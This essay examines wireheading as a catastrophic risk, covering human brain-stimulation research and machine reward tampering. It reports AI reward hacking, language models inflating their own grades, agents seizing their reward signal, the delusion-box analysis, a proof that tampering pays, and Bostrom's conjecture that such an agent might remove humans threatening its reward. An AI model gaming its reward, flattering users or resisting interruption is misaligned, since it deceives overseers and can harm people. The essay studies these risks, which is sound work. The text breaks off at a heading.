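# Wireheading as a catastrophic risk: technical and social accounts

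## What wireheading is and two accounts of its danger

Wireheading is getting reward directly, without the things that the reward exists to promote. The word began in science fiction, where it described people who run an electric current into their own brains, and AI researchers later applied it to machines. Human wireheading is stimulating a person's reward system directly, with electrodes, drugs or designed experiences, instead of through the activities it evolved to promote, such as eating or raising children. In machine wireheading, an artificial agent takes control of the signal that measures its success instead of doing its task. AISafety.info's introductory article *What is wireheading* offers a picture that fits both, in which a counter inside the agent's head registers how satisfied the agent is, and something turns it up without changing the world.

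Robert Heath, a controversial neuroscientist, provided a human case in the 1960s when he let patients press a button that stimulated their own reward centres. They already had electrodes implanted because of illnesses such as epilepsy or schizophrenia. Anders Sandberg and Thomas Moynihan recount in The Conversation (2021) that the patients reported extreme pleasure and an overwhelming compulsion to repeat it. The stimulation gave them the feeling that normally comes with something going well, though nothing else in their lives had improved.

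For machines, the counterpart of that feeling is a number. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that makes choices) takes an action, receives a reward signal, and changes its behaviour so that well-rewarded actions become more common. The designer can't give a training algorithm a goal like "a clean kitchen" directly, so they pick something measurable to stand for it. Sandberg and Moynihan imagine a kitchen robot that is rewarded for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses and ends up pouring the fluid down the sink. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) distinguishes the intended reward, which depends on the true state of the world, from the implemented reward, which depends only on what the agent observes and is the only one used in training.

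The kitchen robot is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the designer meant it to track. Sandberg and Moynihan count this as wireheading, but Africa and Ting use the word only for reward hacking in which the agent tampers with the measurement itself. The narrower usage is useful because the remedies differ. A designer can fix the robot by choosing a better measure, such as the state of the floor. But if an agent can write in its own score, a better measure doesn't help, and the designer has to put the measurement process out of the agent's reach.

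Africa and Ting's own experiment is a very simple case of machine wireheading. They trained two small language models on several tasks, and in one condition each model graded its own answers and received the grade as its reward. When summarising news articles, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy was near 0.05. With an outside grader, accuracy was about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since the models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when their grades were not used as the reward. When the grades were the reward, they overrated them by 0.92.

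Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied both reward hacking and machine wireheading in one small simulated world, where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent also has "needs" that grow over time, and it earns reward by relieving them. It can relieve a need repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up again, which is reward hacking like the kitchen robot's. Metoyer then added an action that resets the needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without that action and in 2 of 80 with it.

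Human and machine wireheading can occur together when an AI system stimulates people. AISafety.info describes the standard thought experiment, in which a powerful AI with the goal "make humans happy" pumps everyone full of heroin. The system raises its measure, human pleasure, by the shortest route, so the machine's reward hacking produces human wireheading. In Herbert W. Franke's 1963 novel *The Orchid Cage*, machines built to maximise happiness reduce people to disembodied pleasure centres. A much weaker version, engagement optimisation, is already in commercial use. It trains or tunes a system to increase how much people use it or how highly they rate it, and such a system can improve its score by changing the user instead of serving the user better. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) points out that people might also wirehead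 themselves by repeatedly asking a helpful AI to make things a little more pleasant.

### An old fear

The fear of wireheading is much older than the electrodes. Sandberg and Moynihan trace it to Victorian Britain, where the biologist Ray Lankester tried to explain in Darwinian terms parasites, which often descend from more complex animals. His favourite example was the barnacle *Sacculina*, which starts life with segments and a distinct head, attaches itself to a host, and turns into a headless blob. Lankester wondered whether people in an age of industrial comfort were drifting towards the condition of "intellectual barnacles". By the 1930s the novelist Olaf Stapledon was writing about civilisations that collapse because of skullcaps that stimulate the brain directly and produce illusory ecstasies. The fear gained its emblem in the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats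 would press a lever for current to the brain.

Writers soon extended the lesson of the rat experiments to whole societies. In 1964 the Polish author Stanisław Lem connected the experiments with cinema, pornography and Disneyland, and conjectured that technological civilisations might withdraw into pleasurable simulations of their own making, which would explain why astronomers have found no sign of them. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent made a similar argument at a 1971 conference on extraterrestrial life, but with drugs and meditation in place of simulations.

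The word "wirehead" comes from the American science fiction writer Larry Niven and is usually dated to 1969, the year of his story "Death by Ecstasy". The story has the idea. Its opening, in the extract on the bookseller AbeBooks' page *Death by Ecstasy*, shows a man dead in an armchair with a cord running from the top of his head to a wall socket, and the narrator calls the device "a current addict's transformer". But the story may not contain the word. A reader in the online forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* browsed the 1969 text, found "current addiction" but no "wirehead", and came across the term in a Niven story from 1973. A forum post is thin evidence, but it is enough to make 1969 only a probable date for the coinage.

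Sandberg and Moynihan conclude from this history that the older an idea is, and the more persistently it returns, the more people should suspect that it is a preconception with little basis in evidence. Each generation has blamed something different, from industrial comfort to beat culture to social media, and Sandberg and Moynihan think these are almost certainly not humanity's most pressing risks. Their warning seems right to me, though incomplete.

 

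The fear's long history is a reason to give less weight to vivid stories, which make up much of the writing on wireheading. It does not show that the fear is false, since a fear can recur for a century before the means to realise it exist. The earlier versions of the fear are also less closely related than they look. Lankester's barnacle degenerates because its host does all the work, not because of pleasure, whereas Stapledon's skullcaps work through pleasure alone. We could therefore infer little from evidence that comfort makes people passive about what would happen to people who could switch on bliss.

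### The technical and the social account

People who take the danger seriously disagree about its source. On the technical account, a strong enough stimulus or optimiser is dangerous in almost any society, so the main remedy is to engineer limits into devices and build AI systems that cannot tamper with their own reward or raise their scores by manipulating their users. On the social account, the harm depends mainly on living conditions, business incentives and institutions, so the main remedy is to change those.

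The technical account starts from the fact that reward systems evolved in environments where almost nothing could trigger them artificially. The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen found that birds preferred a bigger, spottier fake egg to a real one and neglected their own offspring for it. Their response kept growing even when the fake's features were exaggerated beyond anything in nature. Machine wireheading also fits the account well. Metoyer's agents had no poverty or loneliness to escape, yet they abandoned their task. They returned to it in every run once each press of the reset action carried a small penalty. If the technical account is right about people too, compulsive use should rise with the strength and directness of the stimulus, and it should be about as common among contented people as among miserable ones. Large differences between people with equal access to the same stimulus would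 be evidence against the account.

*Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay that defends engineered pleasure, claims that among human subjects with electrodes, only the depressed or deeply distressed stimulate themselves compulsively. If true, this would be a serious problem for the technical account. But researchers have mostly put electrodes into people who were already ill, so there are few contented subjects for comparison. The essay also limits its claim to present-day ways of placing electrodes.

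If the social account is right, the same stimulus should do very different amounts of harm in different settings, and harm should fall when lives improve or sellers lose their incentive, even if the stimulus stays on sale. In *Limbic Capitalism Has Been Driving Addiction for Hundreds of Years*, the historian David Courtwright gives an example of variation between places. By 1999 about 6 percent of residents in Clark County, home of Las Vegas, were compulsive gamblers, more than four times the national rate. Recent arrivals and people with little education gambled most often, many of them resort workers, and some casinos rewarded frequent play with credits for cigarettes and liquor. It would count against the social account if a stimulus led to compulsion at similar rates everywhere, or if compulsions persisted after circumstances improved.

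The Las Vegas figures are weak evidence for choosing between the two accounts. People who like gambling may move to Las Vegas, and a town with machines in its grocery stores differs from other towns in both its social conditions and its exposure to the stimulus, which is consistent with either account. The main question is whether experience with existing pleasures carries over to much stronger ones. Defenders of the social account can point out that no addiction has yet caused a global catastrophe, which Turchin and Denkenberger grant. Defenders of the technical account can answer that every pleasure so far has been weak, slow to spread or expensive compared with what engineers may build.

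The choice of account also affects who is responsible for addressing the problem. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI systems that match highly skilled adults across most mental work in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published that April. They distinguish misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend), mistakes, and "structural risks", which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems and which no change to a single system would have prevented. They list AI-generated entertainment and social companions among the structural risks, because these "can distract us from more genuine pursuits and relationships". They say such problems may or may not count as severe harm. They leave them out of the plan because a single technical fix is unlikely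 and deciding what counts as a solution may require wider political discussion.

Shah and colleagues count sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as misalignment, so their programme covers it. It also covers models that tamper with their own reward functions. With a companion app that flatters a lonely user, the programme would therefore cover the flattery but not the user's retreat from other people. Shah and colleagues do expect better alignment techniques to make society's chosen solutions easier to carry out. If the social account is right, this division of labour is sensible, provided that somebody outside the laboratory works on the problems they leave out. If the technical account is right, they have set aside a problem that engineers are best placed to solve.

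### What a catastrophe would require

A global catastrophe is very great harm on a world scale from which humanity could recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. The usual route from pleasure to either of them runs through mass withdrawal, in which a large share of a population gives up work, family and public life for engineered pleasure. Several things would have to be true together:

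1. Some stimulus outcompetes people's other goals, and goes on doing so after the novelty has worn off.
2. Something delivers it, whether an implant, a drug or a piece of software, at a price and a risk that ordinary people will accept.
3. People use it compulsively. Wanting, the drive to get something, and liking, the enjoyment of having it, depend on partly separate brain systems, so great pleasure need not bring compulsion, and compulsion need not bring pleasure.
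4. Use spreads across countries and classes faster than families, doctors and governments can respond.
5. The withdrawal does serious social damage. This could fail if machines were doing most of the necessary work by then.
6. The damage is permanent. If the children of a lost generation rebuild, the catastrophe was at most a global one.
7. There is a reason to call the result bad. On hedonism, the ethical view that only pleasure and the absence of suffering make a life good, a population in lasting bliss might be a success.

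The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its links. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six factual links had a 70 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it. The chance of all six holding would be about 12 percent. The two accounts differ over how closely the links depend on one another. If a strong enough stimulus brings compulsion and spread with it, as the technical account implies, then most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone will build and deliver one. On the social account, each later link can fail separately, because employers, regulators and friends can intervene and other pleasures can compete.

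Machine wireheading could lead to disaster more directly. An AI system that set its own reward to the maximum might simply stop working, which AISafety.info regards as possibly benign. A powerful system would be dangerous if it acted to keep people from interrupting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conjectured that such an agent might use all its abilities to protect the source of its reward, and that humans could be among the threats it tries to remove. This scenario requires one very capable system and doesn't depend on large numbers of people having cravings, so evidence about human addiction has little bearing on it.

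## What direct stimulation does to brains

The first link in the chain is that a stimulus can override an animal's other goals. The evidence for this comes mainly from rats, and it began with a misplaced electrode. In the autumn of 1953 James Olds, a psychologist who had never worked with animals or brains, arrived at McGill University in Montreal, where the graduate student Peter Milner taught him to operate on rats. Milner later recalled in a memoir that Olds aimed his first electrode at the reticular activating system, a part of the brainstem involved in arousal. Milner had already stimulated that region in other rats, and almost all of them had avoided the places where it happened. Olds's rat sniffed around the spot where it had received the current and went back if someone moved it away. An X-ray showed that the electrode had slipped forward and its tip lay near the septal area, in the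 middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus.

### Rats at the lever

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, followed this up with 15 rats. Each had an electrode in one part of the brain and stood in a box with a large lever. Pressing it sent current through the electrode, at between 0.5 and 5 volts, and brought no other reward. As a control, Olds and Milner switched the current off for half an hour after three hours of testing and watched whether the pressing stopped. They divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat responded at least once. A set of revision notes for schools, SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, gives the results by site:

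| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
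| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The septal rats mostly stopped pressing when the current stopped, so they were pressing for the current, not out of restlessness. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay for hearing, pressed now and then with the current off and never with it on, which suggests they found the current unpleasant. With only one or two rats per site, the resulting map is very rough. Even so, Olds and Milner wrote that the septal reward controlled the animals to an extreme degree, "possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used in animal experimentation" (quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*).

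*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains. A rat that got no current from pressing stepped on the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or less after that. When pressing delivered current, the rate was about 200 an hour with the electrode near the front of the forebrain, often around 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, and as high as 7,000 in one part of the midbrain. In an early sample of 76 electrodes, 36 made rats seek the current, 11 made them avoid it, and 29 did neither.

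Olds worried at first that the pressing was only a compulsion produced by confinement in a small box, so he made the rats travel for the current. In a maze, hungry rats running for stimulation took more than 100 seconds on their first run of the first day. By the fourth day, their first run took 12 seconds. They had not yet felt any current that day, so they seem to have remembered the stimulation and gone to get it. In another experiment, rats had to cross a grid that gave increasingly painful shocks to their feet. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

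Rats given an hour of stimulation a day usually kept pressing at the same rate for as many months as Olds tested them, and one repeated the same pattern daily for eight months. In rats, at least, the attraction outlasts the novelty. When Olds left the current available around the clock, how much the rats pressed depended heavily on the electrode's position. One rat with a hypothalamic electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode, which pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session, pressed only 1,000 times in a whole day of free access, which Olds called genuine satiation.

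Another of Olds's observations fits poorly with the picture of a helpless addict. In a 1956 magazine article, quoted at length in HedWeb's *James Olds*, he described cutting the current to a rat that had been pressing a lever steadily for half an hour. The rat tried the lever about seven times and went to sleep, but a single free shock was enough to start it pressing again. People with drug addictions often keep looking for the drug long after the supply has stopped. The maze rats' eagerness the next morning shows that stimulation leaves some desire behind, but much of the behaviour seems to depend on continued stimulation.

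### Did the rats starve?

Olds and Milner's rats did not starve to death pressing the lever, contrary to the popular version of the experiment. SimpleStudy notes that the rats ate normally outside the box, and that Olds and Milner killed all of them after testing to find the electrode tips under a microscope. Accounts differ only about the first animal, and neither Milner's nor Norgren's mentions starvation. Milner remembered reluctantly killing it and finding its brain too infected to examine. Norgren (2015), drawing partly on conversations as Olds's student, writes in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that it died before the tests were finished.

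The 1956 article may have contributed to the story that rats starve to death for brain stimulation. Olds kept the first rat without food for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. He electrically stimulated its brain when it was halfway down the right arm, and it always stopped there and never went on to the food. This result is striking, but the rat missed a meal and did not starve to death.

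A decade later, *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965) first reported self-starvation. Hungry rats could press for food or for brain stimulation during the same limited period each day. According to the abstract, as quoted on the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange, six of the ten rats with hypothalamic electrodes essentially ignored the food and "self-starved". The other four kept their weight, as did every rat with a septal electrode. The electrodes of the six that starved lay largely within the medial forebrain bundle, a thick tract connecting the midbrain with the forebrain, while those of the other four lay further to the side.

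The design made starvation much easier than it would be in ordinary life. Food was available only while the current was, so time spent at one lever was lost at the other, and a rat that turned to food two hours later found none. According to the same Stack Exchange answer, running wheels have a similar effect. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers who restricted rats' food and measured how much they ran found that a surprisingly large share died. Those deaths don't show that running is irresistibly pleasurable. Routtenberg and Lindy showed that rats can choose stimulation of the right tract over food when the two compete directly. They did not test whether a rat would starve with food within reach all day, which is closer to the situation of a person with a device at home.

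### People with electrodes

Robert Heath's patients at Tulane University in New Orleans, described in the first section, are the usual evidence that the same thing happens in humans. Heath's own findings were more complicated than the reports of extreme pleasure. His 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two patients and concludes that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high frequency for reasons other than pleasure. One of the two, a man with epilepsy, most often chose a site in the thalamus that made him feel he was about to recover a memory. He kept stimulating it even though he never quite recovered the memory and found this frustrating.

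The most notorious case is "patient B-19", from 1972. He was 24 and had a history of epilepsy, depression and drug abuse. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* reports that he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Heath wanted to see if he could change B-19's sexual orientation by stimulating reward sites while B-19 watched pornography and, later, spent time with a prostitute. When B-19 controlled the button himself, he pressed it more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him. Heath described him as overwhelmed by euphoria.

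This result is hard to interpret because the experiment had no sham stimulation for comparison, the subject was ill and had used drugs heavily, and the doctor who described his feelings hoped the treatment would work. The subject was also in custody, which left him in a poor position to refuse. In other research that was no more ethical, Heath tested LSD and another drug, bulbocapnine, on unwitting African-American prisoners, allegedly for the CIA, as proto.life's *the shocking thing about the brain* (2018) recounts. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) found that for almost twenty years nearly all professional and popular accounts of the work were full of praise, until public criticism began in the early 1970s. Heath's records show that some people will press such a button very often, but they can't show how common this is or reliably establish what it felt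 like.

A better-documented case came from ordinary medicine. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) described a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and she began to use it compulsively. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Sometimes she begged someone to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. Over two years the compulsion came to involve anxiety attacks, feelings of unreality and almost complete inactivity.

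Portenoy and colleagues concluded that addiction to deep brain stimulation is possible. That seems right, and it is important for the technical account because no company had designed the device to hold the patient's attention and no doctor had intended the effect. But this was one patient, who was already in chronic pain and controlled the dial herself, so we can't infer from her case what share of people would become addicted.

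### Wanting and liking

Portenoy's patient wanted the current and also wanted to be rid of it. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has argued since the late 1980s that such conflicts are possible because wanting and liking can occur separately. To test this in animals, he needed a sign of enjoyment other than how hard they worked for a reward, and he used their facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. They lick more when they are hungry and the sugar tastes better, and they show this reaction without having to seek out the sugar.

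Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release into the nucleus accumbens and nearby regions. Many scientists had thought of it as the brain's pleasure signal, and the first test of this idea was to remove it. In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), Berridge and Terry Robinson described rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in those regions. The rats would not go and eat, even with food in front of them, and experimenters had to feed them by tube. Yet they licked their lips as much as normal rats when sugar reached their tongues. In the opposite test, mice with extra dopamine from a mutation went after sweet food more eagerly than other mice but showed no more sign of enjoying it.

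In Berridge and Robinson's theory, dopamine gives rewards and the cues that predict them "incentive salience", which makes them stand out and attract the animal. A cue can be a lever, the smell of a bar or the sight of a syringe. Because the attraction attaches to cues, it can return months later when the cue reappears, and it can grow while enjoyment stays the same or shrinks. The theory holds that drug addiction works in roughly this way.

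Enjoyment depends more on opioids, the brain's own relatives of morphine, acting in a few very small places. In *Hedonic Hot Spot in Nucleus Accumbens Shell* (2005), Susana Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid-like drug at many points in the nucleus accumbens shell of rats. In an area of about a cubic millimetre, the drug made the rats lick their lips more at sugar, a sign of enjoyment. Across most of the rest of the shell, it made them eat more but not lick their lips more. Berridge and the Oxford neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach review other hot spots in *Pleasure Systems in the Brain* (2015). All are small, and they seem to work together, so activating one does little if another fails to respond. Wanting is easier to increase because dopamine reaches large parts of the brain.

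This changes how to read the lever experiments. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat whose electrode made it eat also pressed at a high rate to stimulate itself. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated rats through electrodes of this kind and watched their faces. With the current on, the rats ate much more but did not lick their lips more at sugar. If anything, they seemed to like it less. So current that rats will work for can drive them towards food without making them like the food more. Berridge and Kringelbach reread the human cases in this light and noted that B-19 and similar patients had said little about pleasure, as opposed to wanting more, or wanting sex.

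The rats may still have felt something good. A rat's face shows how it responds to a taste, but nobody has an equivalent test for the current itself. Heath wrote of euphoria, and Portenoy's patient had erotic sensations. But the evidence rules out inferring that an animal must be in bliss because it presses all day, and much of the writing about wireheading relies on that inference. The evidence also distinguishes devices that would raise liking from devices that would raise wanting. A device that raised only liking might be easy to put down, a hope that matters to David Pearce, who defends engineered happiness. A device that raised only wanting could take over someone's life while giving them hardly any pleasure, and it looks like the easier of the two to build.

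### What patients with stimulators do

Deep brain stimulation, in which a battery-powered device under the skin of the chest sends pulses through electrodes in the brain, is now a standard treatment for Parkinson's disease and some other movement disorders. Surgeons had implanted the devices in more than 160,000 people by 2019. Many of these patients carry a controller that lets them switch the stimulation on and off or adjust it within limits a clinician has set. Neurologists don't regularly see compulsive use, which suggests that access to a current in the brain is not enough to cause it. Cases like that of Portenoy's patient appear in the journals one at a time; Mind Hacks mentions another from 2005. This is only moderately reassuring, because most of these electrodes target circuits for movement, and the clinician's limits prevent the escalation that would reveal a compulsion.

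Electrodes closer to the reward system are more informative. In *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discuss a man with electrodes in his nucleus accumbens for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He became intensely happy when his doctor turned up the voltage, and at the highest setting he found the feeling too much. He later asked for a setting that would make him somewhat happier than his treatment required, but accepted his doctor's refusal. His case is some of the best evidence that an electrode can produce real pleasure in a person. He did not behave like Portenoy's patient, though he was never free to adjust the voltage himself.

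Such euphoria is far from routine. In 2015 Darin Dougherty and colleagues published a trial in which 30 people with severe depression had electrodes implanted in and around the ventral striatum, the region that includes the nucleus accumbens. After 16 weeks, 3 of 15 patients with the current on had improved substantially, compared with 2 of 14 with it off. If surgeons knew how to produce lasting pleasure with an electrode, more of the patients receiving stimulation would probably have improved.

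Stimulation sometimes dampens reward. Yaakub, Eraifej and colleagues (2025), in *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity*, tested three women with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens for severe anorexia. The women played a game that required learning which of several symbols paid off most often. With the stimulator on, a win did less to make them repeat a choice, and they picked the best symbol less often. High-frequency stimulation probably quiets the surrounding tissue. The women's sensitivity to reward had been unusually high, and it fell towards the healthy level. Three patients are very few, but "stimulating the pleasure centre" clearly misdescribes what happened to them.

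The side effects show how little control doctors have. A review of a biography of Heath in The New York Review of Books mentions thrifty patients who became pathological gamblers and older ones whose sex drive took over their lives. In Paris, a woman with Parkinson's disease became acutely depressed within minutes when her doctors used a contact two millimetres below the one that relieved her symptoms. The depression lifted once they switched it off. The operation is also dangerous. One or two patients in a hundred have a brain bleed serious enough to cause symptoms, and infections and broken leads are more common. People accept such risks to be able to walk or to stop shaking, but few healthy people seem likely to accept them for pleasure, particularly when the pleasure might not come.

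### Stimulation without surgery

A pleasure technology would probably have to work from outside the skull to reach ordinary people. Magnetic pulses and weak currents applied to the scalp reach mainly the surface of the brain. Focused ultrasound can go deeper, using a device on the head to send in sound waves that meet at a point a few millimetres across. There they seem to alter neurons' activity by slightly moving their membranes. The review *Transcranial Ultrasound Stimulation as an Emerging Treatment for Substance use Disorder* (Komarnyckyj, Sherpa and colleagues, April 2026) describes animal and human studies that reached the nucleus accumbens this way. At the time, no regulator had approved low-intensity ultrasound for psychiatric use.

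The most careful experiment on healthy people is the main one in the study by Yaakub and colleagues, who gave 26 adults 80 seconds of ultrasound aimed at the left nucleus accumbens. On other days, the same people received ultrasound to a different region or heard only a recording of the sound. After each session, they played the symbol game in a brain scanner for about an hour. After ultrasound to the accumbens, they were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, and they learned faster from wins but not from losses. Activity in the accumbens also rose more steeply with the reward they expected. Some of this was bad for them, because they repeated choices that had won by luck and usually wouldn't win again.

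Yaakub and colleagues changed how reward steers behaviour by applying a minute of ultrasound to the middle of the reward system from outside the skull. When asked afterwards, the participants could not tell the sessions apart, so the stimulation presumably did not feel wonderful. The result fits the separation of wanting from liking quite well, although a learning game does not measure either directly. The researchers used cautious settings, on one side of the brain only, and expect that stronger ones may do more.

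The effects on mood so far are modest. *Using Low-Intensity Focused Ultrasound to Treat Depression and Anxiety Disorders* describes a 2019 experiment in which healthy volunteers rated their mood higher 20 and 30 minutes after half a minute of ultrasound to the right prefrontal cortex. *Depression in neurodegenerative disease* covers a trial with 19 depressed patients in which ultrasound to a deeper region beat a sham treatment after 24 hours but not after seven days. As of 2026, no published non-invasive method produces anything like strong pleasure on demand.

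The boldest attempts have instead tried to reduce craving. According to *Focused ultrasound neuromodulation for psychiatric disorders*, researchers applied ultrasound to the nucleus accumbens on both sides in four people being treated for opioid addiction. In the two who got the higher dose, craving at the sight of drug cues fell sharply and stayed lower for at least a day. After 90 days all four craved less than at the start, including the two whose low dose had done little at first, so the rest of their treatment may have contributed. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* reports that in a later group of eight, craving fell by about 90 percent and five were abstinent at 90 days. Neither study had a separate group that received only sham treatment. In *Transcranial focused ultrasound to nucleus accumbens reverses fentanyl-induced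 conditioned place preference*, Yoo, Ewell and colleagues (2025) used ultrasound to eliminate rats' preference for a place where they had received fentanyl.

Komarnyckyj and colleagues object to calling the human studies low-intensity. In a related trial for opioid addiction, which exceeded the field's safety limit, a participant suffered a brain injury with small haemorrhages. The limit is not legally binding, and it is based on research on healthy brains, while people who have survived overdoses may have brain damage that makes them more vulnerable. Komarnyckyj and colleagues also warn that repeated treatment of the accumbens might disturb motivation, learning or the experience of pain, and that nobody has yet tracked such effects over time. When they searched trial registers in December 2025, they found eleven planned or running studies of ultrasound for addiction, the largest with 126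 participants.

A consumer product that stimulates the brain this way is still some way off. Yaakub and colleagues scanned each participant's head, simulated how the sound would pass through their skull, and used a specially built device to reach deep enough. Those steps will probably become cheap. The harder problem is that nobody knows which pattern of stimulation, in which cubic millimetre of the brain, would make a person feel very good for long.

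### Turning wanting down

Drugs can also reduce wanting, and millions of people already take one class of them, the GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide. These imitate a gut hormone and were introduced to treat diabetes and obesity. Many people who took them for weight loss also reported losing interest in drinking. Christian Hendershot and colleagues tested this in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), giving 48 people weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and drank less, both on drinking days and in a laboratory session with alcohol freely available, but they did not have fewer drinking days.

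An earlier, larger trial was less encouraging. Mette Klausen and colleagues (2022) gave 127 people with alcohol use disorder either exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, or a placebo for 26 weeks, along with therapy. Heavy drinking fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Brain scans showed a weaker response to pictures of alcohol in the ventral striatum and septal area of those on exenatide. Participants with obesity seemed to benefit from the drug, while the thinnest may have done worse. There is even less human evidence on other addictive drugs. In a laboratory experiment by Gustavo Angarita and colleagues (2021), a dose of exenatide did not reduce the amount of cocaine taken by 13 people addicted to it.

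Semaglutide is the stronger drug, which might explain the difference between the alcohol trials, but so might chance in a group of 48. Nausea, a common side effect, could also put people off drinking without reducing their desire for it, though the lower craving scores suggest that desire fell too. If the effect is real, it weakens the assumption that people cannot escape a compulsion once it takes hold. Portenoy's patient kept asking other people to take the dial away from her. A drug that made her want it less would have given her a way to act on her wish to stop in the hours when she had it, provided she kept taking the drug.

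## When an artificial agent takes over its own reward

A rat needs somebody to place the electrode in its brain and connect the lever, and the need for surgery has helped keep human wireheading rare. An artificial agent may not need such help, because its reward is a number that a computer calculates and passes on. If the agent's ordinary actions can reach that computer, or the sensors that feed it, the agent already has a way to trigger its own reward.

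### Why tampering pays

Africa and Ting consider an agent whose observed reward at every step lies between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the sum of its future observed rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor for every step of delay. Africa and Ting prove in a lemma that tampering is the agent's best policy if three conditions hold: a tampering action always sets the observed reward to 1, that action is available in every situation, and honest work on the task earns, on average, at most a fixed value that is less than 1.

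Suppose the task pays at most 0.8 a step and the discount factor is 0.9. Three plans are then worth the following:

1. An agent that tampers at every step collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. No plan can be worth more, because no step pays more than 1.
2. An agent that does the task once and then tampers for ever collects at most 0.8 now and 0.9 × 10 = 9 later, which makes 9.8.
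3. An agent that always does the task collects at most 0.8 × 10 = 8.

The proof depends on comparing 10 with 9.8. An agent that spends one step on the task loses 0.2, even if it gets the maximum reward at every later step. In general, if the task gives a reward of at most *r* and the discount factor is γ, the loss is at least 1/(1 − γ) − (*r* + γ/(1 − γ)), which simplifies to 1 − *r*. The discount factor cancels out, so the result holds for an agent that cares only about its next reward as well as for one that plans centuries ahead.

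An agent's patience starts to matter when tampering delays its reward, because a more patient agent will accept a longer delay. Suppose the agent must first spend some steps breaking into the computer and gets no reward during them. With two such steps, tampering is still worth 8.1, slightly more than honest work, but with three it is worth only 7.3. If the discount factor is 0.99, honest work is worth 80, and tampering is still worth more even when the break-in takes 22 steps.

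### The delusion box

Engineers could build agents that maximise something other than reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked whether such agents would be safer. Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. With each action, the agent can send the box a small program that rewrites whatever the world sends before the agent observes it. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

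They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power:

- The reward maximiser programs the box to show a reward of 1. It doesn't know at first that the box exists, but it will use the box at the latest once its probability for the box exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is the average reward it can earn honestly. If *r* is 0.8, the threshold is about 83 percent.
- The goal-seeker has a goal defined by what it observes, such as a sensor reading that counts as success. It fakes the reading if that is quicker than earning it.
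- The prediction-seeker scores by predicting its next observation, so it makes the box show something predictable.
- The knowledge-seeker looks for observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible. It mostly leaves the box alone, because a signal that it wrote itself teaches it nothing.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. This design avoids the delusion but gives up most of what people want machines for, since an agent that seeks only knowledge has no particular reason to clean a kitchen or cure a patient.

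The reward maximiser only has to overwrite the reward. Everything else it observes can stay accurate, so, unlike a human drug user, it can still reason and follow what is going on around it. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker, by contrast, have to replace their view of the world with an invented one.

### Judging plans by present goals

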